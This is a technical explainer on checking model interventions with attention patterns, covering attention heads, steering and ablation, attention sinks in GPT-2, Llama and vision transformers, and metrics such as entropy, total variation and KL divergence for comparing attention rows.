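# Checking model interventions with attention patterns

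## Attention, interventions and what it means to preserve a computation

A transformer language model predicts text by using attention heads to move information between tokens, which are the words or pieces of words in its input. For each token, a head computes attention weights over that token and the ones before it, and these weights determine how much the head copies from each. Researchers record attention weights to see how a model routes information, and many compare the weights before and after an intervention. An intervention is a deliberate change to the model's activations, learned weights or attention rule, made to study or alter its behaviour. Whether matching attention weights show that the model still works as it did before depends on how a head works and on what counts as working the same way.

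### One attention head, step by step

Every token position in a transformer has a running vector, the residual stream, which begins as the token's embedding (the vector that represents the token). *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as a communication channel that does no processing itself. Each layer reads from it through a linear projection and adds a result back. A typical layer has a block of attention heads, which move information between positions, and a feedforward block, or MLP, which works on each position separately.

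A head takes the residual stream at each position, after a normalisation step, and multiplies it by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value. The attention score between token $i$ and an earlier token $j$ is the product of $i$'s query and $j$'s key, divided by the square root of the head's width $d$:

$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}$$

The softmax function then turns the scores in a row into weights. It exponentiates each score and divides by the total:

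$$a_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{m \le i} e^{s_{im}}}$$

Finally the head adds up the values in proportion to the weights, multiplies the sum by an output matrix $W_O$, and adds the result to the residual stream at position $i$:

$$\text{output}_i = \Big(\sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, v_j\Big) W_O$$

The sums stop at $i$ because of the causal mask, a rule that bars a token from reading later ones.

Suppose an input has three tokens: the start token (a special token that many models place at the beginning of the input), "red" and "car". For simplicity, the head has width one, so each query, key and value is a single number. At "car" the query is 1, and the keys of the three tokens are 2, 1 and 0, so the scores are also 2, 1 and 0. Their exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11. Dividing each by this sum gives weights of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. If the values are 0, 4 and 2, the weighted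 sum is 1.16. The three weights are the last row of the head's attention pattern on this input. The full pattern has one row per token.

Each row sums to 1, so no weight can change alone. Suppose an intervention lowers the start token's score from 2 to 0 and leaves the other scores unchanged. The weights become 0.212, 0.576 and 0.212. The weight on "red" more than doubles although its score is the same, and the ratio between the weights on "red" and "car" does not change. *Inherited Heads* (2026), a study of how audio language models track speakers, added a bias to the scores of one segment of the input before the softmax. It notes that such a bias "does not create attention; it moves it". Of the attention that the segment gained, about 42% came from the prompt tokens, 17% from the other segments, and 41% from the attention sink, a token, usually the first, that receives a large share of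 attention regardless of its meaning.

Adding the same constant to every score in a row, on the other hand, changes nothing. Scores of 12, 11 and 10 give exactly the weights that 2, 1 and 0 give, because the common factor cancels in the division. Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Don't Lose Focus*, draw out what this means for an intervention that adds a vector $r$, at strength $\lambda$, to a head's queries. The score of token $j$ shifts by $\lambda\, r \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d}$, and only differences between these shifts matter:

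$$\delta_{ij} - \delta_{ij'} = \frac{\lambda}{\sqrt{d}}\; r \cdot (k_j - k_{j'})$$

If $r$ is orthogonal to every difference between keys, the attention pattern does not change, however large $\lambda$ is. Identical weights before and after an intervention therefore do not imply identical scores.

### Where a head reads and what it copies

The formulas have two parts. The QK path, which consists of the queries and keys, determines where the head reads. The OV path, which consists of the values and the output matrix, determines what the head copies from there. Elhage and colleagues call the two "completely separable", and the algebra supports this. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) combines the query and key matrices into a single matrix $W_{QK}$, and the value and output matrices into a single matrix $W_{OV}$. The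 attention weights depend only on $W_{QK}$ and the residual stream, while $W_{OV}$ acts on each token's vector separately.

An attention map shows a head's attention weights but not the values they multiply. *Legible-by-Construction* (2026) notes that anyone can plot and read an attention pattern, whereas a value is a dense vector whose coordinates need not correspond to anything a person could name. In the example above, changing the value of "red" from 4 to −4 changes the head's output from 1.16 to −0.80 but leaves the attention map unchanged.

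Elhage and colleagues also describe a way to hold attention patterns fixed. The method is to run the model once, record every head's pattern, and then run the model again with each head forced to use its recorded pattern, regardless of its new queries and keys. They introduced this as a thought experiment about very small models. For an intervention, freezing attention means running the modified model with the attention patterns from the unmodified one. This separates the part of the intervention's effect that passes through changed attention from the part that does not.

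The separation between where a head reads and what it copies holds within one head but not across layers. A head in the second layer computes its queries and keys from a residual stream to which the first layer has already written, so a change to what an early head copies alters where a later head reads if it reaches that head's queries or keys. If the change reaches only the values, it alters what the later head copies but not its attention pattern. On a fixed input, layers before the intervention cannot change, so counting their heads as "preserved" makes the result look better than it is.

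### The kinds of intervention

Activation steering adds a fixed vector to a model's internal activations to change its behaviour in a chosen way. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026), for instance, pushes a model from one language to another by adding a multiple of a "language" direction to the residual stream at one layer. Its control is a random vector of the same length, since any vector of that length might disturb the model. The effect depends on where the vector is added. As Luo and colleagues point out, a vector added to the residual stream alters queries, keys, values and MLP outputs at once. One added to a head's queries affects that head only through its attention scores.

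Ablation removes a component's contribution. Ferrando and colleagues list the usual substitutes: zero, the component's average over many inputs, or its state on another input. They warn that zeros in particular can take the model away from the activations it normally produces, so the experiment measures the effect of unusual activations as well as the effect of removing the component. Researchers can also ablate a single direction by subtracting a state's projection onto it, which leaves the orthogonal part unchanged.

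Pruning makes the removal permanent. *Mechanistic Failure Modes of Weight Pruning in Transformer Language Models* (2026) zeroes the weights of whole heads and MLP neurons in GPT-2 small (117 million parameters), without retraining afterwards. A pruned head's attention map is uninformative because zero queries make every score zero and the attention weights uniform, so the comparison has to use the surviving heads. A gentler method replaces a unit with a constant. *Causal Mechanism Reduction* (Asiaee, 2026) shows that this constant can be folded into the next layer's bias, which gives a smaller network that computes exactly what the network with the constant computes.

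Activation patching copies an internal state from one run into another to see what effect that state has. In an illustration from Ferrando and colleagues, inserting an MLP output from one prompt into the run on a second prompt changes the prediction from "Italy" to "France".

A related intervention replaces a state with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction of it. A sparse autoencoder is a separate small network that learns to approximate a state as a combination of a few directions from a large dictionary. The rest of the model then runs on the reconstruction, which is never perfect.

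The last kind of intervention changes the attention rule itself. Researchers can extend the mask so that no token can attend to a chosen position, or add a bias to selected attention scores, as in the audio experiment.

### Three things that "preserved" may mean

People who compress models usually say a computation is preserved if the smaller model gives the same answers or scores as well on a benchmark. People who compare attention maps mean that the heads distribute their weights as before. In the most demanding sense, the model must still go through the same causal steps. Asiaee contrasts the first sense with the last, and observes that pruning and the study of causal structure perform much the same operation on a network and differ mainly in the kind of fidelity they require.

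To test whether a computation is preserved in the third sense, one can compare the network with a simpler causal model of what it does, such as "find the name, then copy it". *Causal Abstraction* (2023) supplies the theory. The standard test is the interchange intervention, a form of activation patching, which *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes as taking the internal representation from one input and swapping it in while the network processes another. If the simple model is right, it predicts the network's answer after the swap. Success on every swap means that the simple model describes the network exactly, and a lower success rate means that the description is approximate. However, even a randomly initialised network can score well if the experimenter may use a sufficiently flexible nonlinear map to match the simple model's variables to the network's states,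 a known weakness that Asiaee reports from earlier critics.

Comparing two models doesn't always require a full description of either. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) studies whether two networks implement the same high-level algorithm, without first specifying that algorithm. Someone checking an intervention has a similar question, but the paper's method compares internal representations rather than attention weights.

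An invented example shows how these senses can differ. A toy model reads a start token and two numbers, then returns the sum of the numbers. At the second number, an attention head gives weight 0.8 to the first number and 0.2 to the start token, whose value is zero. The head copies the first number to the second number's position, an MLP layer adds the two, and the output layer prints the sum as a digit.

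- **Outputs only.** After pruning and retraining, the head puts all its weight on the start token and the MLP layer simply doubles the second number. On test prompts such as "3 3" and "4 4" every answer is right. But replace the first 3 by a 5 and the original model returns 8, while the modified one still returns 6.
- **Attention only.** An intervention flips the sign of the head's values. The weights do not move, and the model now subtracts: for "2 5" it returns 3.
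- **Causal steps only.** The head's weight on the first number falls to 0.4 but its values double, so it copies the same amount as before, and the output layer prints "seven" where it used to print "7". The map has changed and so has the output token. The model still fetches the first number and adds it.

Someone could object that printing the answer in the third case is also a causal step. That is fair, and it is a reason to say which steps one means before claiming that a model has kept them.

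Different attention patterns can give the same output in real models as well as in toy examples. *Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* (2026) starts from the observation that training constrains a model's behaviour but generally not how the model realises it internally. *On Identifiability in Transformers* (Brunner, Liu and colleagues, 2019) proves something similar for attention. In the "red car" example, weights of 0.465, 0.045 and 0.490 also give an output of 1.16, although the head now reads far more from "car" than from "red". A head's output is a weighted sum of value vectors, and when there are more tokens than the head has dimensions, some of those vectors are combinations of others, so one can shift weight among them without changing the sum. Once the input exceeds the head's width by at least two tokens, there are in general infinitely many rows of valid weights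 with the same output. The paper studied BERT, whose heads have width 64, so inputs of 66 tokens suffice. There is less room for such shifts when a head puts nearly all its weight on one token. The proof also doesn't show that any actual intervention produces one of these alternatives, only that they exist.

### The basic check

A researcher runs the unmodified and modified models on the same tokens, saves the attention weights of every head in both, and compares them head by head and row by row. If each model writes its own continuation instead, the texts diverge and the rows no longer correspond. Several metrics can summarize the differences as a number, and the choice of metric affects the conclusion.

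In a typical example, *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) compares two steering methods on Gemma2-2B, a small open model, with the prompt "How can I make a cake?", and plots the absolute differences in attention weights. One method, PrOSV, has a narrow effect on the maps. The other, FSSV, sharply reduces the weight that tokens give to themselves and the attention among the content words of the instruction. The paper suggests that this might explain why PrOSV does less harm to the model's other abilities. But a stronger disturbance elsewhere could also cause both the altered maps and the lost abilities, and a case study with one prompt and one steered concept cannot rule that out.

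Swapping the attention patterns is a more direct test. *Shared Weights, Selected Computations* (2026) does this in looped transformers, which run the same layers several times. An unsteered run was given the attention patterns of a steered run on the same input but kept its own values. In a model labelled D8L6, this raised accuracy from 39.2% to 61.6%, compared with 99.7% under full steering. In a second model, Ouro, the swapped patterns alone produced 248 correct answers out of 256, compared with 251 under full steering and none without steering. Changed attention therefore carried part of the effect in D8L6 and nearly all of it in Ouro. A plot of the differences in attention weights would not by itself have shown this difference between the models, so deciding what a match or mismatch between two sets of maps means requires experiment as much as algebra.

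## Why heads attend to the start token

In most large language models, the first token of the input is an attention sink for many heads. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) traces the pattern back to Clark and colleagues, who in 2019 found heads in BERT that seemed to perform a no-op, an instruction that does nothing. Xiao and colleagues coined the term "attention sink" in 2023 while working on streaming models, which keep only a window of recent tokens in memory. They found that text generation broke down when the first few tokens fell out of the window, but stayed stable when those tokens were always kept. In 2024 Sun and colleagues connected sinks with massive activations, which occur when a few coordinates of the residual stream reach values far above all the others at certain tokens. These values hardly depend on the input, and attention concentrates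 on the tokens that have them.

The start token receives a large share of attention. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) cites Qiu and colleagues, who measured a 15-billion-parameter model and found that its first token received 46.7% of all attention on average and 83% in one layer. Barbero and colleagues ran 170 prompts through three Llama 3.1 models and counted the heads that give the start token more than 80% of their attention on average. These made up 46% of heads in the 8-billion-parameter model, 73% in the 70-billion model and 78% in the 405-billion model. The 78% is a share of heads, although their introduction presents it as a share of attention. It implies that the start token gets at least 62% of the attention in the largest model.

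### The no-op account

Each row of attention weights sums to 1, so a head has to put its weight somewhere even when nothing in the text is relevant to it. According to the no-op account, the weight goes to the start token because that token's value vector is close to zero, so the head adds almost nothing.

Take the "red car" example again with different numbers. At "car", the head gives weight 0.90 to the start token, 0.06 to "red" and 0.04 to "car" itself. The values are 0.05, 4 and 2. The output is then

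$$0.90 \times 0.05 + 0.06 \times 4 + 0.04 \times 2 = 0.365$$

The start token receives nine tenths of the attention but supplies only about an eighth of the output. If the head had divided all its attention between the two words in the same ratio of 3 to 2, the output would have been 3.2. The ratio between the other weights determines the mixture that the head copies, and the sink mass determines how much of that mixture reaches the output. When the sink mass is high, small changes in it therefore matter. If it falls from 0.90 to 0.80 and the ratio stays the same, the output nearly doubles to 0.68, although the two attention maps look much alike.

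Barbero and colleagues show a head in the first layer of Gemma 7B that attends sharply to the previous token when it is an apostrophe, and to the start token otherwise. Of the value vectors they plot, the start token's has the smallest norm (length) and the apostrophe's has the largest. Guo and colleagues had earlier found a head in Llama 2-7B that is active on code but attends mostly to the first token on Wikipedia text. The same head can therefore have a high or low sink mass depending on the kind of input.

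### A task that forces a sink

These cases show that models use sinks as no-ops, but not that they have to. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (Ran-Milo, 2026) proves that they have to for one artificial task. Each input has a start token, one trigger token at a random position, and ordinary tokens everywhere else. Separate coordinates mark each token's type, and the remaining coordinates hold random content in every token except the start token. At the trigger, the model must output the average of all tokens so far except the start token. At every other position, it must output zero.

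The theorem concerns a single layer of softmax attention. For any $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ above zero, there is an error level $\eta$ such that every model with a worst-case error of at most $\eta$ satisfies

$$a_{i,1} \ge 1 - \varepsilon \quad \text{at every non-trigger position } i$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the inputs. As the error goes to zero, the weight on the start token has to approach 1.

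The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the head keeps some fixed share of its weight on ordinary tokens at a position where it must output zero. Ran-Milo shows that the values of those tokens must then be close to zero, using short inputs, where there is little else to cancel them. But the head uses these values to compute the average at the trigger. Two inputs that differ only in one ordinary token would therefore get almost the same output there, although the right answers differ.

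For models with several layers, the theorem guarantees only that at least one layer has a sink at some non-trigger position, and it doesn't determine which. In a trained model with four layers of four heads, one head in the last layer gave the start token almost no attention while others formed clear sinks. Ran-Milo also replaces the softmax with ReLU attention, which sets negative scores to zero and does not force the weights to sum to 1. A ReLU model can solve the task exactly with no attention on the start token, and the trained ReLU models solved it without a sink. The requirement that weights sum to a fixed total therefore causes the sink.

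How far this result applies beyond the artificial task depends on its assumptions. The theorem covers models with attention but no MLPs, and requires the output away from the trigger to be exactly zero. Súkeník, Lampert and colleagues (2026), in *Sink vs. diagonal patterns as mechanisms for attention switch and oversmoothing prevention*, object to the further assumption that any pair of token vectors occurring somewhere in a sequence must also occur at positions 2 and 3. This is hard to reconcile with models that add position information to the token vectors, because the same word then has a different vector at position 40 than at position 2. They derive Ran-Milo's main theorem from a more general result that does not need this assumption. The simplest version of their result assumes that the start token's value is zero and sets geometric conditions on the other token vectors. It is sufficient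 that these vectors all point away from the start token's vector, and they found that this holds in the middle layers of GPT-2 small, Llama 3.1-8B and Gemma 7B. The argument for necessity therefore looks fairly robust for heads that must sometimes output nothing.

### The over-mixing account

The no-op account explains what a sink does for one head, but not why it would help a model to have most of its heads idle most of the time. Barbero and colleagues propose that idle heads protect a deep model from over-mixing. Every attention layer blends the vectors of different tokens, and repeated blending tends to make the vectors more alike until the model can no longer distinguish them.

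They measure mixing by how much a small change to token $i$ at the input changes the vector of token $j$ after $L$ layers, and derive an upper bound:

$$\left\| \frac{\partial v_j^{(L)}}{\partial v_i^{(0)}} \right\| \le C^L \sum_{\text{paths } i \to j} \bar a^{(L)} \cdots \bar a^{(1)}$$

Here $C$ limits how much any one layer can amplify a change. Each path is a route that information can take from $i$ to $j$, moving to a later token or staying in place at each layer. Each factor $\bar a$ is the sum of the heads' attention weights for that step and a term for the residual connection. Attention that goes to the start token is unavailable to these paths, so a strong sink shrinks the products. The derivation ignores how the change alters the attention weights, so it gives a reason to expect the effect but not an exact limit.

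The account predicts stronger sinks in larger models and models trained on longer inputs. The Llama figures fit the first prediction, though they come from three models that may differ in more than size. Barbero and colleagues tested the second by training models of about 120 million parameters on 5 billion tokens each, varying only the length of the training inputs. Models trained on inputs of 128 tokens had almost no sinks, while those trained on longer inputs had many. Validation losses were similar throughout, so a small model that handles only short inputs seems to perform about as well without sinks. Their test of removing the start token from Gemma 7B, discussed below with the other removal experiments, also fits the account.

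Súkeník and colleagues accept that preventing over-mixing requires sparse attention, but argue that it doesn't require a sink, because a token can also avoid mixing by attending only to itself. Counting heads with at least 40% of their attention on the diagonal, this pattern occurs in 6% of the heads of GPT-2 medium, 0.6% of those of Llama 3.1-8B and 9.5% of those of Gemma 7B. Denser attention doesn't always make tokens more alike, since the value and output matrices can push them apart again, but this seldom happens in trained models. When Súkeník and colleagues replaced the attention patterns of Llama 3-8B with uniform ones, the similarity between tokens rose markedly.

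They argue that sinks are nevertheless more common because training usually penalises large weights, and a sink needs smaller ones. In a simplified setting with $n$ mutually orthogonal tokens, the penalty on the query and key matrices is proportional to $\sqrt{n}$ when every token attends to the start token, because one direction is enough to pick out that token. The penalty is proportional to $n$ when every token attends to itself, because the head has to tell all the tokens apart. For 100 tokens, the ratio is 10 to 100. The comparison is less clear when tokens benefit from the update they get by attending to themselves, since a model with a sink must then produce that update in its MLP.

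### How GPT-2 builds its sink

A head needs some way to recognise the first token. Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026), in *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, a short paper at the ACL conference, trace how GPT-2 small does it. GPT-2 has a learned vector for each position, which it adds to the embedding of the token there. Its heads also add a fixed vector, the query bias $b_Q$, to every query, and another, $b_K$, to every key. Multiplying out the score gives four terms. Two of them don't depend on the token that the head reads from, so they cancel in the softmax. Leaving out the scaling factor, what remains is

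$$(x_i W_Q)\cdot(x_j W_K) \;+\; b_Q\cdot(x_j W_K)$$

where $x_i$ and $x_j$ are the residual streams at the two positions. The first term depends on both tokens. The second is a fixed preference for token $j$ that is the same whichever token is doing the reading, and in most deep layers it is far larger for position 1 than for any other. It gets that way in three steps.

1. The first layer's MLP transforms the vector for position 1 into a signal with massive activations at three coordinates of the residual stream, numbers 138, 378 and 447. Each lies more than 15 standard deviations from the mean.
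2. Later layers read this signal through their key matrices $W_K$, which respond strongly to those same coordinates.
3. The resulting key points in nearly the same direction as the query bias. For all other positions, the position signal gives a key that points away from it.

To test this, Ran-Milo and colleagues took 300 inputs of 40 tokens each, split equally among ordinary language, mathematics problems and code. They measured the average attention weight from tokens in the second half of each input to the first token, over all heads in layers 4 to 11 of 12. They did this under ten conditions, an unmodified baseline and nine changes.

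| Condition | Weight on first token | Share of baseline |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.563 | 100% |
| Set query biases to zero | 0.251 | 44.7% |
| Give position 1 the vector for position 2 | 0.017 | 3.0% |
| Swap the processed position signals of positions 1 and 2 | 0.035 | 6.2% |
| Swap the raw position vectors at the same point | 0.557 | 99.0% |
| Set the first token's own embedding to zero | 0.561 | 99.7% |
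| Skip all MLPs | 0.283 | 50.3% |
| Remove all position vectors | 0.099 | 17.5% |
| Zero the key weights at the three coordinates | 0.367 | 65.2% |
| Zero the key weights at three random coordinates | 0.563 | 100.0% |

Perfectly uniform attention would give about 0.034 on this measure, so swapping the processed signals leaves the first token with no more than an average share. Swapping the raw position vectors does nothing, which shows that later layers use the processed signals instead. It also doesn't matter which word comes first. Removing either the query bias or the three coordinates still leaves a sizeable sink, and Ran-Milo and colleagues conclude that other components contribute too.

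### Other models use other circuits

The GPT-2 circuit cannot be general, because models without query biases, without MLPs or without position vectors also form sinks. Many current models use RoPE, which encodes position by rotating queries and keys through an angle that depends on the position. *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks* (2026) moved the start token of Llama 2-7B to position 16. A sink formed there, but the sink score at position 1 barely fell, from 0.932 to 0.918. Evidently, the start token and the first position can each produce a sink.

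*Attention SinkおよびMassive Activationの発生機序の分解* (木谷, 大橋 and colleagues, 2026), a Japanese conference paper without peer review, separates the two causes in Llama-3.2-3B. In the first layer, the sink appears at the start token wherever that token is placed. The start token's key is only about a quarter as long as an average key, but it points much closer to the direction of the average query than the average key does (cosine similarity 0.52 against 0.01), and changing the rotation makes little difference. By the third layer, a sink also appears at the first position, whatever token is there.

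The second cause seems to be the causal mask. The first token can attend only to itself, so its attention weight on itself is always 1. When 木谷 and colleagues blocked all tokens from attending to the first one, the second token could attend only to itself, and the sink moved to it. When they forced a token elsewhere in the input to attend only to itself, the sink moved there as well. They don't yet know how a token attending only to itself leads to massive activations.

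Models also differ in where sinks begin. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026) examined three models with about one billion parameters, each at ten stages of training, and found no start-token heads in the first two layers at any stage. The paper treats this as universal, but Llama-3.2-3B has a sink in its first layer, and so does Gemma 7B, in its apostrophe head. Someone checking an intervention should therefore measure each head's normal sink mass in the model they are using.

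### Sinks that carry information

The sinks described so far add almost nothing to a head's output. Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* that others are broadcast sinks, where many tokens attend to one token because its value is substantial, and each receives a copy of that value. Both kinds appear as the same bright vertical stripe in an attention map. In the "red car" example, raising the start token's value from 0.05 to 3 would raise the head's output from 0.365 to 3.02 without changing the map.

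Two measurements separate the cases. The value norm of a no-op sink must be small. If the sink $s$ gets at least $1-\varepsilon$ of the attention, the output has norm at most $\delta$, and no value is longer than $V_{\max}$, then

$$\|v_s\| \le \frac{\delta + \varepsilon V_{\max}}{1-\varepsilon}$$

since the other tokens together can cancel at most $\varepsilon V_{\max}$ of the sink's contribution. A broadcast sink has a value of ordinary length, and its output has a rank close to 1. Rank here counts the independent directions in the table of outputs, one row per token. If every token gets the same vector, scaled by its own attention weight, there is only one direction.

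Fesser and colleagues first trained small models on tasks that call for one mechanism or the other. In the no-op task, tokens that needed no update from the attention head put 99.3% of their attention on the sink, while tokens that needed one put 1.2% there. The sink's value vector was about 125 times shorter than an ordinary one. Setting it to zero left the error at 0.019. Replacing it with an ordinary value vector raised the error to 0.500, and redirecting the attention to other tokens raised it to 0.144.

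The broadcast task required a two-layer model to pick one token from the input and add a transformed copy of it to all the others. Both layers gave the chosen token over 90% of their attention. Setting its value to zero raised the error from 0.048 to 4.37 in the first layer and to 3.07 in the second. Replacing its value in the second layer with the chosen token's value from another input changed the answer to fit that input, but the same replacement in the first layer had little effect. So two strong sinks on the same token can have different functions, and zeroing a value shows only that the model needs something there.

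The large-scale tests are all on vision transformers, which split an image into patches and treat them as tokens. In two families of these models, DINOv2 and OpenCLIP, the main sink in early layers is [CLS], an extra token that stands for the whole image, and in deeper layers it is one of the patches. In the largest DINOv2 model, sinks in early and middle layers have values less than a fifth of the usual length, and zeroing those values changed the model's final representations little. Sinks in deep layers have values of normal length and outputs of rank close to 1, and zeroing their values changed the final representations substantially. However, replacing the value of one of these deep-layer broadcast sinks with the value from a different image had little effect. These sinks therefore seem to add much the same vector whatever the image, which is closer to a constant offset than to information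 about the input.

Fesser and colleagues also tested architectural changes meant to remove sinks. Registers are extra learned tokens with no content of their own. They took over most of the sink attention in DINOv2, but the sinks on them fell into the same two groups. Gating multiplies a head's output by a learned factor, so the head can output nothing without a sink. In a vision transformer trained for 50 epochs, gating reduced no-op sinks from 0.25 per image to none but raised broadcast sinks from 0.09 to 3.80. The team then added a global pathway, a separate branch that pools all tokens into one vector and returns it to each token. They also added a training penalty on shared updates that go through attention.

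| Model | Broadcast sinks per image | ImageNet accuracy | Pascal VOC segmentation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.09 | 0.602 | 0.601 |
| Gating | 3.80 | 0.610 | 0.595 |
| Global pathway with penalty | 0.04 | 0.549 | 0.527 |
| Both | 0.53 | 0.606 | 0.610 |

The model with the fewest broadcast sinks has the worst scores. Gating increases the number of broadcast sinks about 40-fold but hardly changes the scores. Language models may also tend to keep their sinks when given an alternative. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026) reports adding a learnable sink, a parameter meant to absorb spare attention, to a language model. The learnable sink replaced the first token as the main sink in some heads but not in others.

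The broadcast account applies less clearly to start tokens in language models. In a vision transformer, every token can attend to every other, so a patch can collect information about the whole image. In a causal model, a start token at the beginning of the input can attend only to itself, so its vector is the same for every input. It can broadcast only a constant, although the weight each token places on it can still vary with the input. *BOS Summary* (2026), which covers models that process both images and text, cites work arguing that the sink encodes global information that shapes the output. If the sink is the first token, the causal mask prevents it from containing information about the current image or text. Súkeník and colleagues mention two functions that such a token could still serve: marking tokens with a shared vector for later layers to use, and helping a model count tokens.

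### Sink mass as a sign of health

A stable sink mass after an intervention does not show that the model is intact. In the no-op experiment above, replacing the sink's value left every attention weight in that head unchanged but raised the error 27-fold. Checking an intervention therefore requires measuring the value norm as well as the attention weight. In a causal language model, one measurement before the intervention and one after are enough, because the start token's value in each head is the same for every input. This check clearly applies to interventions that add a vector at every position, including the first.

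A drop in sink mass can also have several causes. The head may have lost its no-op and begun to copy irrelevant tokens, or the input may contain the pattern it responds to, as with the apostrophe head. The sink may also have moved to another token, which would look like a loss if only position 1 were measured. Checking the size of the head's output helps with this last case, because the output stays small and the head remains idle if the new sink also has a near-zero value.

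## How to measure a change in attention

On an input of a few hundred tokens, each head's attention pattern contains tens of thousands of weights, so comparing two patterns requires a summary. Every summary loses information, and two reasonable summaries can rank the same two changes in opposite orders. In the formulas below, $p$ is one row of a head's attention weights in the unmodified model, $q$ is the same row in the modified model, and $p_j$ and $q_j$ are the weights on token $j$.

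### Describing one row

Sink mass, $s$, is the weight on the sink token. Dividing each of the other weights by $1-s$ gives the content attention:

$$\pi_j = \frac{p_j}{1-s}$$

Sink mass doesn't measure which content words a head attends to. A head could shift its attention from one word to another without changing its sink mass.

Entropy measures how widely a row spreads its weight:

$$H(p) = -\sum_j p_j \ln p_j$$

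The entropy of an attention distribution is 0 when one token has all the weight and $\ln n$ when $n$ tokens share it equally. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. Entropy doesn't depend on which tokens have the weight, so a head that moves all its attention from one token to another has an entropy of 0 before and after.

Effective support, $e^{H}$, converts entropy into the number of tokens that would give the same entropy if they shared the weight equally. A common alternative is $1/\sum_j p_j^2$, which depends more on the largest weight. The size of the focus set is a cruder count, defined as the smallest number of tokens that together hold a chosen share of the attention. Luo and colleagues found that in contexts of about 250 tokens, fewer than 30 tokens hold 80% of a head's attention. All of these counts have the same limitation as entropy.

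One can also record only which tokens rank highest. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) computes a lower and an upper limit for each weight under every disturbance up to a given size, then checks whether any allowed combination of weights would change the top $k$ tokens. If none would, the top $k$ is guaranteed to stay the same under those disturbances. Suppose the limits are 0.45 to 0.60 for the sink, 0.30 to 0.50 for one word and 0.12 to 0.20 for another. The first two ranges overlap, but the weights must sum to 1, so the first word can have at most $1 - 0.45 - 0.12 = 0.43$. This is below the sink's minimum of 0.45, so the sink stays on top. A ranking is easy to interpret, but it would not show a fall in the sink's weight from 0.95 to 0.55.

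### Comparing two rows

Cosine similarity treats the rows as vectors and measures the angle between them:

$$\cos(p,q) = \frac{\sum_j p_j q_j}{\|p\|\,\|q\|}$$

It is 1 for identical rows. Because it multiplies weights together, the largest ones dominate, and in most heads the largest is the sink.

Total variation is the share of attention that has moved:

$$\text{TV}(p,q) = \tfrac12 \sum_j |p_j - q_j|$$

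This measure is the easiest to interpret, but it gives the same value to a shift of attention from the attention sink to a word as to an equally large shift from one word to another.

Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence from the unmodified row depends on ratios between the old and new weights:

$$\text{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_j p_j \ln\frac{p_j}{q_j}$$

It is large when a token that had substantial weight loses most of it. Exchanging $p$ and $q$ generally gives a different number, so a paper has to state the direction. The result is infinite if any token with weight in $p$ has none in $q$. Jensen-Shannon (JS) divergence avoids both problems by comparing each row with their average, $m = (p+q)/2$:

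$$\text{JS}(p,q) = \tfrac12\,\text{KL}(p\,\|\,m) + \tfrac12\,\text{KL}(q\,\|\,m)$$

It never exceeds $\ln 2$, about 0.693. Neither divergence shows which tokens gained.

The change in focus-set mass, $\Delta M$, is a measure that Luo and colleagues devised for steering. With $F$ as the focus set of the unmodified row,

$$\Delta M = \sum_{j\in F} q_j - \sum_{j \in F} p_j$$

A negative value means that attention has moved from the focus tokens to the rest. Luo and colleagues use a share of 80% to define the focus set and report how often $\Delta M$ falls below various thresholds, pooling heads and generation steps. The size of $\Delta M$ cannot exceed the total variation, because total variation is the largest change in weight in any set of tokens. $\Delta M$ does not capture movement inside the focus set or inside the rest. It also counts the sink like any other token, so when the sink alone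 holds 80% of the attention, $\Delta M$ is the change in sink mass.

### A case where the measures disagree

For example, an attention row might have weights of 0.80 on the sink, 0.15 on token A and 0.05 on token B. Change 1 swaps the weights of A and B. Change 2 lowers the sink's weight to 0.60 and doubles the weights of A and B to 0.30 and 0.10.

| | Unmodified | Change 1 | Change 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
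| Weights (sink, A, B) | 0.80, 0.15, 0.05 | 0.80, 0.05, 0.15 | 0.60, 0.30, 0.10 |
| Sink mass | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Entropy (nats) | 0.613 | 0.613 | 0.898 |
| Effective support (tokens) | 1.85 | 1.85 | 2.45 |
| Content attention (A, B) | 0.75, 0.25 | 0.25, 0.75 | 0.75, 0.25 |
| Cosine similarity to unmodified | 1 | 0.985 | 0.958 |
| Total variation | 0 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| KL from unmodified (nats) | 0 | 0.110 | 0.092 |
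| JS (nats) | 0 | 0.0262 | 0.0242 |
| $\Delta M$ (80% focus set) | 0 | 0 | −0.20 |

Change 1 is smaller than change 2 by cosine similarity and total variation, but larger by KL and JS. Total variation measures the absolute amount of weight moved, which is twice as large in change 2. KL depends on proportional changes, and token A loses two thirds of its weight in change 1, while the sink loses only a quarter in change 2.

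Sink mass, entropy, effective support and $\Delta M$ do not detect change 1, although the head's preference between the two words has reversed. Content attention does the opposite, reversing completely in change 1 and staying the same in change 2. Which change matters more depends on what the head does. Swapping A and B is a serious fault if the head picks one of two names to copy, but doubling the amount may be worse if the head adds a small correction that later layers add to other corrections.

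### Weighting attention by the value vector

None of these measures takes account of what the head copies. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, introduced the standard remedy. They write a head's output as a sum with one vector per token:

$$\text{output}_i = \sum_j a_{ij}\, f(x_j), \qquad f(x) = (xW_V + b_V)\,W_O$$

One measure is the length of the weighted vector, $\|a_{ij} f(x_j)\|$, instead of $a_{ij}$ alone. Here $f(x)$ is the value vector after the output matrix, and $b_V$ is a fixed vector that some models add to every value.

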